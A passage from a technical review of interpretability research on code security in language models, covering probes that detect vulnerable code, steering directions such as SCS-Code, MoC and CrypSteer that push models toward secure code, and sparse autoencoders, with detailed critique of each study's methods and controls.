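The training pairs were Python functions from SVEN with four types of weakness: path traversal (CWE-22), command injection (CWE-78), SQL injection (CWE-89) and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. For each model, Wiryadi tried different layers, pooling methods and regularisation strengths, and kept the combination with the highest AUC in cross-validation. Both the cross-validation and the final split kept all code from one project on the same side. Max pooling gave the highest AUC for four models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a variant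 that uses 16-token windows did better.

On 152 held-out functions with the same four weaknesses, the probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, they classified 72–77% of the functions correctly. These results are more reliable than those from cross-validation, because choosing the best of many combinations tends to favour ones that scored well by chance. For Devstral-Small, the AUC fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.77 on the held-out functions.

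Wiryadi then applied the same probes, without retraining, to PatchEval, a collection of real disclosed vulnerabilities and their fixes. Of its Python vulnerabilities, 234 were not labelled with any of the four CWEs used in training, and developers had fixed 147 of these by changing a single function. On those 147, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher in 61–67% of cases, and all five results were significantly better than chance. On all 234, the range was 62–69%.

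The effect is small. A win-rate of 61% means about 90 correct rankings out of 147, compared with 73 or 74 from guessing. The agreement between the five models is also weaker evidence than five separate studies would be, because all five results come from the same training pairs and the same 147 vulnerabilities.

The "new" weakness types may also be closely related to those in the training data. The exclusion rule compares CWE numbers, so a vulnerability labelled only CWE-77 would count as new, even though CWE-77 is the parent of CWE-78. A stricter test would exclude whole branches of the CWE hierarchy. The win-rates were 64–80% on 169 vulnerabilities that shared a CWE with the training data.

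Wiryadi's preliminary runs on weaknesses typical of C and C++ performed at chance level. Melo and colleagues found a signal in C code, but they trained and tested within the same collections, so it isn't clear whether the language, the amount of data or the type of weakness explains the difference.

### Asking the same models for a verdict

A probe is useful only if it finds something that simply asking the model would not. Wiryadi therefore asked each reviewer model whether a function contained a vulnerability, using prompts with no examples (no-shot), a few worked examples (few-shot), or an instruction to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought).

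There were also two ways to read the answer. One takes the word the model writes. The other uses the logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. They give the probabilities of YES and NO at the point where the verdict belongs, and these combine into a score:

$$\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

This score can be higher for the vulnerable function than for its fix even if the model would answer NO for both. The table shows win-rates on the 147 vulnerabilities, with the prompted answers read from the logits. An asterisk means the probe did significantly better than that prompt.

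| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Devstral-Small | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-shot | 50.3% | 48.6%* | 33.6%* | 49.0% | 43.8%* |
| Few-shot | 49.3%* | 45.6%* | 35.4%* | 56.5% | 44.5%* |
| Chain-of-thought | 56.2% | 53.1% | 44.7%* | 55.5% | 57.8% |
| Probe | 63.4% | 66.9% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 61.2% |

The probe has the highest win-rate for all five models, but its lead over chain-of-thought is significant only for DeepSeek-Coder-33B. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the lead is about five vulnerabilities out of 147.

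The exception is DeepSeek-Coder-33B prompted without examples, which ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly, much worse than chance. Reversing its rankings would give about 66%, more than the probe's 60.8%. (These prompted figures cover only the functions for which the model gave a verdict.) The logits therefore contained information about the difference, but with the wrong sign. A small set of labelled examples would have been enough to discover this, and the probe had a whole labelled training set. A fairer comparison would also let the researcher use those examples to adjust the prompted scores.

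The written verdicts were of little use for ranking because models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict 72–97% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. Chain-of-thought prompts produced fewer identical verdicts than the other prompts. Models answered YES for the vulnerable function and NO for the fix in only 1–13% of all pairs.

Part of the probe's advantage over written verdicts comes from forcing those verdicts into one of two words. Suppose a probe gives the vulnerable order route a score of 0.69 and the fixed one 0.57. It ranks them correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would call both insecure. Rounding the probe's scores to yes or no would create ties too, so the comparison with written verdicts exaggerates the advantage of reading activations.

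Yu and colleagues report a wider gap. Their probes, one for each type of weakness, classified 69%, 79% and 82% of functions correctly for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while prompting reached 51%, 49% and 40%. The 40% is low partly because the largest model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. The probes used activations from a prompt that included four labelled examples, and their accuracy fell to 66%, 68% and 75% when the prompt contained only the code.

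### Reviewing code and writing it

Wiryadi's probes are meant for reviewing code. Companies often use coding agents based on closed models, whose activations they can't record, but they can run an open-weight model over the finished code. A high probe score reflects how the reviewer model processes that code, and isn't direct evidence of why the author, whether a person or another model, wrote it that way.

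In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also studied models as readers of code. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages to find individual neurons involved in malware detection in three models. Strengthening the neurons that helped detection and suppressing those that hindered it could raise accuracy, while doing the opposite pushed the models towards giving every package the same answer. These effects varied greatly in size between models, so results for one model may not apply to another. Malware also differs from insecure code because its author intends the harm.

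Using the author model as its own reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Attention heads can't look ahead, so the two versions of the order route produce identical activations through the bracket after `VALUES` and differ only from the next token on, when the choice has already been made. A probe trained on such pairs can only detect what follows the choice. To study what precedes it, a researcher has to compare different contexts that lead the model to different choices.

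Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made such a comparison in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. They made one small change at a time to the prompts of CWEval tasks, such as changing a single letter, to produce 18 variants for each token. Three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters wrote code for every variant at temperature 0. In one case, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a V led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to omit a path traversal check.

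For each variant, Sternfeld and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They then trained probes on these activations to predict whether the resulting program would pass both the functional and the security tests. The average AUC was about 0.70. It was higher for weaknesses in handling untrusted input, such as path traversal (0.753), than for unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption key (0.674).

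They suggest that the model decides the overall structure of a function, including any checks, before it starts writing, but picks individual settings only when it reaches them. SQL injection fits this explanation poorly because its AUC was 0.780, even though in the order route it depends on a choice at a single token. The grouping may also be too favourable to the explanation, since they sorted the weaknesses by hand and describe the two groups by where the highest and lowest scores fell.

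These probes use the author's activations before the choice, which makes them more relevant to the question of why a model writes insecure code. But they still have limits:

- Each probe covers one model, one programming language and one weakness, and a random split divides the prompt variants. Two changes to the same word can end up on opposite sides, so the probe may have learned which part of the prompt had the typo. Holding out whole tasks, or at least whole positions in the prompt, would test this.
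- The target combines function and security. A probe could score well by predicting which prompts lead to broken programs.

Yu and colleagues trained their probes on finished functions, then used them during generation to predict at each token whether the code was about to become insecure. The 69–82% accuracy may not hold for this use, because the training data contained no unfinished functions. Halfway through the order route, for example, the program has read the form but hasn't yet built a query.

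Neither kind of probe shows that the signal affects what the model writes, and high probe accuracy does not reliably predict whether changing the signal would change the code.

### Duplicated code

Programmers copy code, so the same function often appears in several projects. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can label the test copy correctly just because it was trained on the same function. The first control is to remove exact and near duplicates before splitting the data. Splitting by project then keeps many of the remaining copies in the same set, but not code that one project has copied from another.

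Both members of a pair should also go on the same side of the train/test split. They are near duplicates with opposite labels, so training on one and testing on the other can push the probe toward the wrong label and make it look worse than it is. Melo and colleagues report that the way they split pairs changed the AUC by 0.055 for probes on the last token and by 0.016 for probes on averaged activations.

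*LPASS* (2025) shows how duplicates can get into an evaluation. In that study, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues split C and C++ functions at random and copied samples to fill up small classes. Copying is harmless if it happens after the split and only in the training set. They also calibrated their estimates on two datasets and tested them on a third to check whether the estimates apply to new data. But one of the three, PrimeVul, merges four collections that include the other two, so this test is less independent than it appears.

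### Surface cues

A probe can also succeed by detecting features that often accompany secure code, rather than security itself. Fixes often add an `if` statement, raise an error or call a function with "safe" or "escape" in its name. Fixes for many types of weakness share these features, so testing the probe on new types does not rule out that it relies on them.

A security probe could also use structural cues. *LPASS* trained probes to predict two measures of code complexity, one of which was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The paper's figures imply that these probes chose the right one of five complexity levels roughly half the time. (Wiryadi cites the study as using probes to classify vulnerabilities, but it used fine-tuned models for that.) An added check creates another path, so a security probe might partly be measuring complexity.

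The most important control is a classifier that gets only the text. A researcher counts the words and symbols in each function, fits the same kind of logistic regression to the counts, and tests it on the same splits. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything about security beyond what these counts capture. Wiryadi reports no such baseline, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the 61–67% depends on the models. This is a realistic concern because Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for detecting malicious prompts had learned superficial patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar data.

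Other controls target particular cues:

- **Length:** Vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average in one of the datasets that Melo and colleagues used. They removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from length, and the best AUC for each model stayed between 0.64 and 0.66.
- **Names and syntax:** A researcher can write examples in which the cue and the weakness come apart. For the order route, one could be a query that joins two fixed strings, which has a plus sign but is safe. Another could insert the user's text with a Python f-string, which is unsafe but needs no plus sign. If the first scores higher than the second, the probe is responding to the plus sign.
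- **Signs of editing:** Every pair consists of an older and a newer version, so a probe may distinguish code before and after an edit instead of insecure and secure code. Harmless edits, such as tidying up a function, would make a good comparison. Melo and colleagues could not run this control for lack of data. A suitable C++ dataset had only 16 examples.
- **Chance:** Swapping the labels in a random half of the training pairs destroys any real signal. If the retrained probe still does well on test pairs with correct labels, something is wrong with the split or the evaluation.

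### Labels that carry an analyser's errors

If a probe learns to predict a static analyser's alerts instead of security weaknesses, it will still look accurate on any test set that the same analyser labelled.

The earlier example of 1,000 programs shows how bad this can get. Half of them were insecure, and the analyser flagged 83.2% of the insecure ones and 76.8% of the secure ones. Suppose that a probe predicts the alerts perfectly. Measured against the analyser's labels, its AUC is 1. Measured against the truth, it is

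$$0.5 + \frac{0.832 - 0.768}{2} = 0.532$$

which is hardly better than guessing. Now suppose that another probe identifies every insecure program correctly. Of the flagged programs 52% are insecure, and of the unflagged ones 42%. Against the analyser's labels, this perfect probe would have an AUC of only

$$0.5 + \frac{0.52 - 0.42}{2} = 0.55$$

A researcher who relied on the analyser would keep the useless probe and discard the perfect one.

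Random errors do less damage. If a tenth of the test labels in each class were wrong at random, a probe with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74. But an analyser's errors are rarely random, because they follow its rules. For example, a probe could easily learn to recognise the network setting that triggered Semgrep's most frequent alert on BaxBench.

The same problem affects any internal method that uses labels to decide what to look for, including directions calculated from average activations and features chosen for being active on "insecure" code. Benchmark labels need checking too. Sternfeld and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than a third of CyberSecEval's vulnerable samples could be reproduced with its own static analyser. Labels from real fixes don't depend on the analyser's rules, but they have other errors. A fix may come with unrelated changes, and the "secure" version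 may still contain another flaw.

The main control is to test the probe against labels from a different source, such as exploits, security tests or a hand-checked sample. The programs that the analyser labelled wrongly are especially informative. In the example, the analyser flagged 384 secure programs and missed 84 insecure ones. A probe that responds to the weakness should score the 84 missed programs higher than the 384 flagged ones, while a probe that has learned to predict the alerts should score them lower.

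## Extracting a security direction and steering generation with it

Researchers can find a security signal in a model's activations without training a probe. They average the activations on secure code and on insecure code, then subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector is usually called a direction. They can measure how closely the model's activations align with it, and add it to the activations while the model writes to see whether the code changes.

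### The mean-difference direction

Let $D_+$ be a set of secure programs, $D_-$ the matching insecure ones, and $a(x)$ the activation vector for program $x$ at some layer. The mean-difference direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but an invented example with two entries shows how this works:

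| Program | Secure version | Insecure version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order route | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Login page | (6, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Average | (4.5, 3) | (2.5, 3) | (2, 0) |

The direction is (2, 0). Both fixes raise the first entry by 2, so the average change is 2. They change the second entry by opposite amounts, which average to 0. Differences between the two tasks also cancel, because each task has one secure version and one insecure version. But anything that regularly accompanies a fix stays in the direction. If secure versions are usually longer, for example, the direction will partly reflect length.

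Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation lines up with the direction:

$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The insecure order route has a similarity of 0.24 and the secure one 0.51. Both values are positive, so the sign alone doesn't show whether a program is secure.

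Steering changes the activation during generation:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the insecure order route's activation moves from (1, 4) to (3, 4), and its similarity rises from 0.24 to 0.6. With $\alpha = -1$, it moves to (−1, 4), with a similarity of −0.24. The remaining layers take the changed vector as input, so the effect on the code depends on how they process it. If steering raises the logit of the question mark by 1 relative to the quote mark, a model that would have chosen the quote mark 60% of the time now chooses it 36% of the time. But a model that would have chosen the quote mark 99.9% of the time still chooses it 99.7% of the time.

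### SCS-Code: a direction from multiple-choice answers

Wendlinger and colleagues call their steering method SCS-Code. They took pairs of secure and insecure programs from CyberNative, put both programs into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one the model would choose. In one pair, both programs list the files in a folder that the user specifies. The insecure program joins the user's text to a shell command, while the secure one passes it as a separate argument.

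They then recorded the residual stream twice for each prompt, once with the letter of the secure version added and once with the letter of the insecure version. The direction is the average difference between the two recordings. Because the two prompts differ only in that letter, they did not have to decide how to pool activations across a program. The secure version was (A) in about half the prompts, so that the direction would not just distinguish the two letters.

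The model never writes code in this setup. The direction comes from answers to a question about two finished programs, so it may not match what happens in the model when it completes a half-written function.

The direction computed from about 50 pairs was around 99% aligned with the one from the full dataset. The average therefore converges quickly, but it would converge just as quickly on a superficial cue that all the pairs shared.

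To see whether the activations separate secure from insecure answers, Wendlinger and colleagues looked at their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In Llama3.1-8B, the first component reflected which letter the prompt ended with. The second clearly separated secure from insecure answers at layer 15, but not at layers 5 and 25. They show the separation in histograms but don't report accuracy on new pairs.

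### Other languages, correctness and types of weakness

Directions extracted from Python, C++ and Java pairs were similar, with cosines from 0.58 to 0.95 across five models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

All the directions come from the same kind of multiple-choice question, but that shared format can't explain most of the similarity between languages. Wendlinger and colleagues also extracted a direction for functional correctness in the same way, using programs with planted bugs, and its cosine with the Python security direction was much lower, ranging from 0.02 in Llama3.1-8B to 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. In the DeepSeek model, however, the "security" direction may partly be a direction for good code in general.

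They also tested whether activations differ by type of weakness, using only insecure programs and recording activations at the last token of each. Plots of the activations showed clusters for four groups: unsafe use of `eval`, unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from untrusted data), memory errors and missing input validation. According to the paper's text, these clusters appear around layers 20 to 25. But when a simple classifier predicted the group from the two plotted dimensions, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was highest at layer 14, at 0.72, and only 0.44 to 0.48 at layers 20 to 25. The classifier also had easy cues, such as the word `eval`, which presumably appears in every program in the first group.

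### What steering did to generated code

Wendlinger and colleagues tested steering on CodeGuard+, a benchmark with 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python. Unit tests check whether a program works, and a program counts as insecure if either CodeQL or another analyser, SonarQube, flags it. For all three languages, they used the direction from 50 Python pairs and added it at a single layer to every token of the prompt and the answer.

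The table gives the share of working programs that were secure, and secure-pass@1, the share of all programs that both worked and were secure.

| Model | Secure, of working: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Secure-pass@1: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 47.1% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.5% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8% | 57.3% | 60.8% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
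| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 56.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 53.4% | 57.4% | 62.8% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 51.0% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Steering towards security raised secure-pass@1 for all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. In five of them, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points. For Llama3.1-8B, which most of the paper's analysis uses, that share rose by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, so its higher secure-pass@1 comes almost entirely from writing more programs that work.

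This matters for the control experiment, which used only Llama3.1-8B. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave a secure-pass@1 of 49.0%, compared with 52.9% for the security direction, so the direction clearly had an effect that random vectors did not. But among working programs, 60.9% were secure with random vectors and 61.9% with the security direction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same control would have been more informative on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite or CodeLlama-7B, where steering had a larger effect on security.

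The paper's margins of error come from ten runs on the same 91 prompts, so they don't reflect how much the results would change with other tasks. The effect of steering also varied by weakness. Steered Llama3.1-8B wrote mostly secure code on the SQL injection tasks, but none of its programs for the code injection (CWE-94) or log injection (CWE-117) tasks were secure.

Other methods sometimes did better than steering. With Llama3.1-8B, constrained decoding, which forces the model to use certain safe code fragments and avoid unsafe ones, reached a secure-pass@1 of 59.2%, compared with 52.9% for steering. Combining the two gave 61.6%. On CodeLlama-7B, steering did much better than SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method (48.2% against 25.5%), because most of the fine-tuned model's programs did not work. The comparison for Mistral-7B appears to contain an error, because the row for steering repeats the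 figures for unsteered CodeLlama-7B. With the value from the table above, steering and SafeCoder would be about equal.

On CWEval, which uses tests instead of analysers, steering raised secure-pass@1 by 1.1 to 3.3 points in four models, from baselines of 13.6% to 19.0%.

### MoC: separate directions for separate weaknesses

SCS-Code adds the same vector to every token, even if the code has nothing to do with security. Yu and colleagues designed a more selective method called Mixture of Corrections (MoC). It has one direction for each type of weakness and adds a direction only when the probe for that weakness flags the model's current activations:

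$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha(t) \sum_{j \in F} v_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of weaknesses flagged at the current token. The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks as the model writes more tokens, because repeated corrections would otherwise build up and spoil the output. In the order route, steering should use the SQL injection direction if the model starts to build a query from strings, but it should not use the memory-error direction.

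Yu and colleagues calculated the directions in four ways, including the mean difference and the probe's weights. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%, depending on the variant. With the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models, no variant raised the share by more than 1.2 percentage points.

The paper's headline result for the 7-billion-parameter model, a gain of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in functional correctness, combines figures from two variants. One gained 8.9 points in security and 1.3 in correctness. The other, the probe-weight variant, gained 7.5 in security and 2.1 in correctness. Correctness was measured on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks, so it isn't known whether the programs written for the security tasks still worked.

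With the probe-weight variant, CodeQL's secure share for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose to 84.3% when Yu and colleagues added the directions, but it also rose to 80.4% when they subtracted them, even though subtracting should make code less secure. They suggest that the directions partly cancel when all are subtracted at once. Part of the gain may instead come from disturbing the model in general, for example if it then writes simpler code that gives CodeQL less to flag. Steering with random vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

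The selective approach seems to protect correctness. The probe-weight variant's HumanEval score fell from 82.0% to 77.0% without the requirement that a probe flag the activations, and to 69.6% without the shrinking factor.

### CrypSteer: 48,000 pairs of cryptographic code

Whether a method needs a separate direction for each weakness depends on how similarly the model represents the weaknesses. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara et al., 2026) studies this in code that calls cryptographic functions, where a fix often changes just one argument. For example, a fix might replace the broken hash function SHA-1 with SHA-256, or a 1,024-bit key with a 2,048-bit one.

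The pairs covered ten kinds of misuse in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Language models wrote 300 programs for each combination of misuse and language, or 12,000 in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned each program into a secure and an insecure version. Each pair came in four forms, for a total of 48,000 pairs. The forms differ in whether the value is stored in a variable or passed directly, and in whether a helper function creates it.

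For each pair, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the body of each program and subtracted the insecure average from the secure one to get what they call a repair vector. Repair vectors for the same kind of misuse were similar across languages, with a mean cosine of 0.61 to 0.69 in the five models, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different kinds of misuse in the same language.

It may seem odd that a single direction could work for ten kinds of misuse that have so little in common. But suppose ten directions of equal length all have a cosine of 0.12 with each other. Their average then has a cosine with each of them of

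$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.12}{\sqrt{10 + 90 \times 0.12}} \approx 0.46$$

Even if the ten directions were unrelated, the figure would be $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, because each one is part of the average. A shared direction can therefore work when it only combines ten separate fixes. To show that the fixes have something in common, a researcher has to leave one kind of misuse out of the average and test whether the direction still helps with it. The average of the other nine would have a cosine of 0 with the missing direction if the directions were unrelated, and about 0.26 if their pairwise cosines were 0.12.

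Simply averaging the repair vectors would give some kinds of misuse far more weight than others, because the longest vectors were 14 to 23 times as long as the shortest. The method, CrypSteer, therefore scales all the vectors to length 1. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th scaled vector, it looks for the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i \cdot w)^2$$

This is the first principal component. CrypSteer tries each of the first ten components with both signs and keeps the one that points towards the secure version for the most kinds of misuse. The extra step added little in four of the five models, where a plain average of the scaled vectors did about as well.

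### Steering away from cryptographic misuse

Lu and colleagues had each model write 6,000 programs for 200 new prompts. The table shows the share that handled the targeted cryptographic choice securely. The last column gives the gain when they extracted the direction from data that excluded the targeted kind of misuse.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Reversed | Gain (points) | Gain with target left out |
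|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 33.2% | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 6.9 | 6.5 |

The gains range from 5.28 to 15.00 points, and reversing the direction made all five models write less secure code. Between 73% and 95% of the gain remained when the direction came only from other kinds of misuse, which is good evidence that the direction is more than a collection of separate fixes for each kind of misuse.

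The test is less strict than it sounds because some kinds of misuse are closely related. When broken hash functions were left out, the data still contained message authentication codes based on MD5, which is itself a broken hash function. Constant salts and constant initialisation vectors are also similar, since both values should be random. Leaving out whole groups of related misuses would be a better test. Lu and colleagues also chose the layer and the strength of steering using all ten kinds.

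The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose by 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points. A program was structurally valid if it compiled or parsed and used the required functions in a sensible order. The researchers didn't run functional tests, because the programs had no common way to be called. In a blinded check of 600 programs, one of the researchers agreed with the automatic security label 97% of the time.

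Target security fell with steering in two of the 50 combinations of model and misuse. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's rate of secure salts fell from 68.8% to 62.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate of secure message authentication codes fell from 93.5% to 91.2%. The share of programs that were both secure and valid fell in eight combinations. In the Qwen2.5-7B case, it fell from 81% to 70%, mostly because more programs were invalid. Each combination has only 20 prompts, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

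A direction made for one kind of misuse did not always prevent that misuse better than the shared direction. For predictable random numbers, the mean difference calculated from that misuse in the same language made the code from all five models less secure, while the shared direction made it more secure in all five. A direction that separates secure from insecure programs well therefore isn't guaranteed to improve new code when it is added during generation.

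### Surgical Repair and a comparison of directions

Surgical Repair, which Sandoval (2026) discusses in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, finds a direction using instructions instead of programs. It compares the activations at the end of an instruction to write a secure implementation with those at the end of a paired instruction to write an insecure one. The resulting direction reflects the difference between the two instructions, which may not match the difference between secure and insecure programs.

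Lu and colleagues compared directions built in the style of Surgical Repair, SCS-Code and CrypSteer on the same 200 prompts. Surgical Repair raised target security by 0.2 to 4.9 points and SCS-Code by 0.3 to 13.4 points, but CrypSteer raised it more than either in every model. With Llama3.1-8B, SCS-Code produced slightly more programs that were both secure and valid than CrypSteer did (58.5% against 57.2%), though the difference was not significant.

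The comparison probably favours CrypSteer. All three methods used the same layer and strength, and the layer was chosen with probes trained on the CrypSteer program pairs. SCS-Code normally uses the layer where its own direction has the most effect, and the Surgical Repair direction came from only 144 pairs of instructions that Lu and colleagues wrote for the test.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) add separate directions for safety and correctness at selected attention heads.

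### Are models "aware" of the flaws they write?

Wendlinger and colleagues' most direct evidence for their "awareness" claim comes from two password-hashing functions, one of which uses MD5. They calculated the cosine similarity between the security direction and the activation at each token, at layer 15 of Llama3.1-8B. The three highest values were all in the secure function, and the three lowest were all in the one that uses MD5.

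The paper illustrates this with a single pair. To support the word "often", it would need to report how frequently the flawed line has the lowest similarity across many insecure programs, which it does not. The separation at layer 15 comes from many pairs, but it concerns answers to a multiple-choice question, not code the model was writing.

The direction could also be tracking the names of functions that are known to be insecure. Programmers have warned each other about MD5 for years, so a model may process the name in a distinctive way wherever it occurs. A direction that responded to names like `md5`, `eval` and `os.system` would separate many of the training pairs and produce the same coloured example. As with probes, test programs in which the cue and the weakness come apart would help to tell the difference:

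- **A suspicious name without a flaw.** A program might use MD5 only to find duplicate photos on the user's own computer, or mention it in a comment.
- **A flaw without a suspicious name.** The `cancel_orders` route, which lets one user delete another's orders, is an example.

If the similarity is low for the first kind and normal for the second, the direction is probably tracking names. Wendlinger and colleagues don't report a test like this.

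The CrypSteer results make it less likely that names are the whole explanation. Some of its pairs differ only in a number, such as the length of a key, and the shared direction also helped with held-out kinds of misuse. In one example from Lu and colleagues, replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 changed the activations at later, identical words, including the variable `result`, so the model carries some information about the choice forward. That information may be only that SHA-1 appeared earlier. CrypSteer also uses a different direction, so its results can't confirm what the SCS-Code direction represents.

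As with probes on finished code, the coloured example can't show whether the model represents the flaw before writing it, because the low similarity at the token `md5` appears after the model has chosen that token.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are "aware" of flaws in the sense of being able to report them. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a description of SQL injection and four labelled examples, but it recognised only 1% of the vulnerable functions. In *Broken by Default*, models found most of the flaws in their own programs when asked to review them. But telling them in advance to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on tasks that involved allocating memory in C. *Broken by Default* suggests that they had learned the unguarded version as the correct one, because most C code on the internet lacks such checks. For those tasks, it seems unlikely that the models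 recognised the flaw while writing and only needed a reminder to avoid it.

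## Finding security features with sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A mean-difference direction adds together everything that regularly changes between insecure and secure programs. In the order route, the fix removes the plus signs, adds question marks and moves the user's values into a separate argument. The model may represent each of these changes separately. Because the direction combines them, a researcher can't tell which change it responds to, even if it separates new programs well.

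Single entries of the activation vector don't help much either, because models seem to represent more ideas than their vectors have entries. Several ideas therefore share each entry, which researchers call superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

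A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network meant to separate the ideas mixed together in a model's activations. It writes each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one idea.

### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ with one number per feature:

$$z = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

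JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds that feature's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Most entries of $z$ are therefore zero, which is why $z$ is called a sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers can steer with it like any other direction. Training minimises

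$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the network use fewer of them.

An invented example with two entries and three features shows how this works:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| SQL command | (1, 0) |
| Strings joined with a plus sign | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Text from a web form | (−0.6, −0.8) |

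Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and every threshold is 1. A fixed SQL command has the activation (5, 0). The dot products are 5, −3 and −3, so only the first feature is active, and the decoder returns exactly (5, 0). A greeting built by joining strings has the activation (−3, 4), which activates only the second feature, and the decoder again returns the exact activation. An activation with two entries can therefore represent three ideas, as long as only one is active at a time.

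An SQL command built by joining strings contains two of the ideas, so its activation is (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4). The dot products are now 2, 2 and −4.4. The encoder picks the right two features but gives each a value of 2 instead of 5, so the decoder returns (0.8, 1.6). The squared error is 7.2, and with $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is 9.2. Training would adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, but in real models some error always remains.

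### Choosing a layer, a dictionary and the features

Researchers must first choose a layer, and published studies disagree about the best one. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a separate SAE for each layer of CodeLlama-7B and detected vulnerabilities best with layers 4 to 8. Tahimic and Cheng searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b and ended up with features in layers 16, 19 and 25. The choice of token also matters. Tahimic and Cheng used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, while Shan and colleagues used the last token of a finished piece of code.

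The next choice is the size of the dictionary. If it is too small, one feature may still cover several ideas. If it is very large, one idea may split into several features, such as one for joined SQL strings in Python and another for the same flaw in Java. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries with 24,576 features per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma 2B. Shan and colleagues trained their own with 16 features for each entry in the activation, which gives 65,536 features for a model whose activations have 4,096 entries.

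The researcher then ranks the features on contrastive pairs. In the Java study, the score of feature $j$ is its average absolute change between the buggy and the patched version:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| z_j(\text{buggy}_i) - z_j(\text{patched}_i) \right|$$

This score ignores the sign of the change. Suppose one feature is always 2 higher in the buggy version, while another is 5 higher in half the pairs and 5 lower in the other half. The second feature ranks higher, although on its own it doesn't show which version has the bug.

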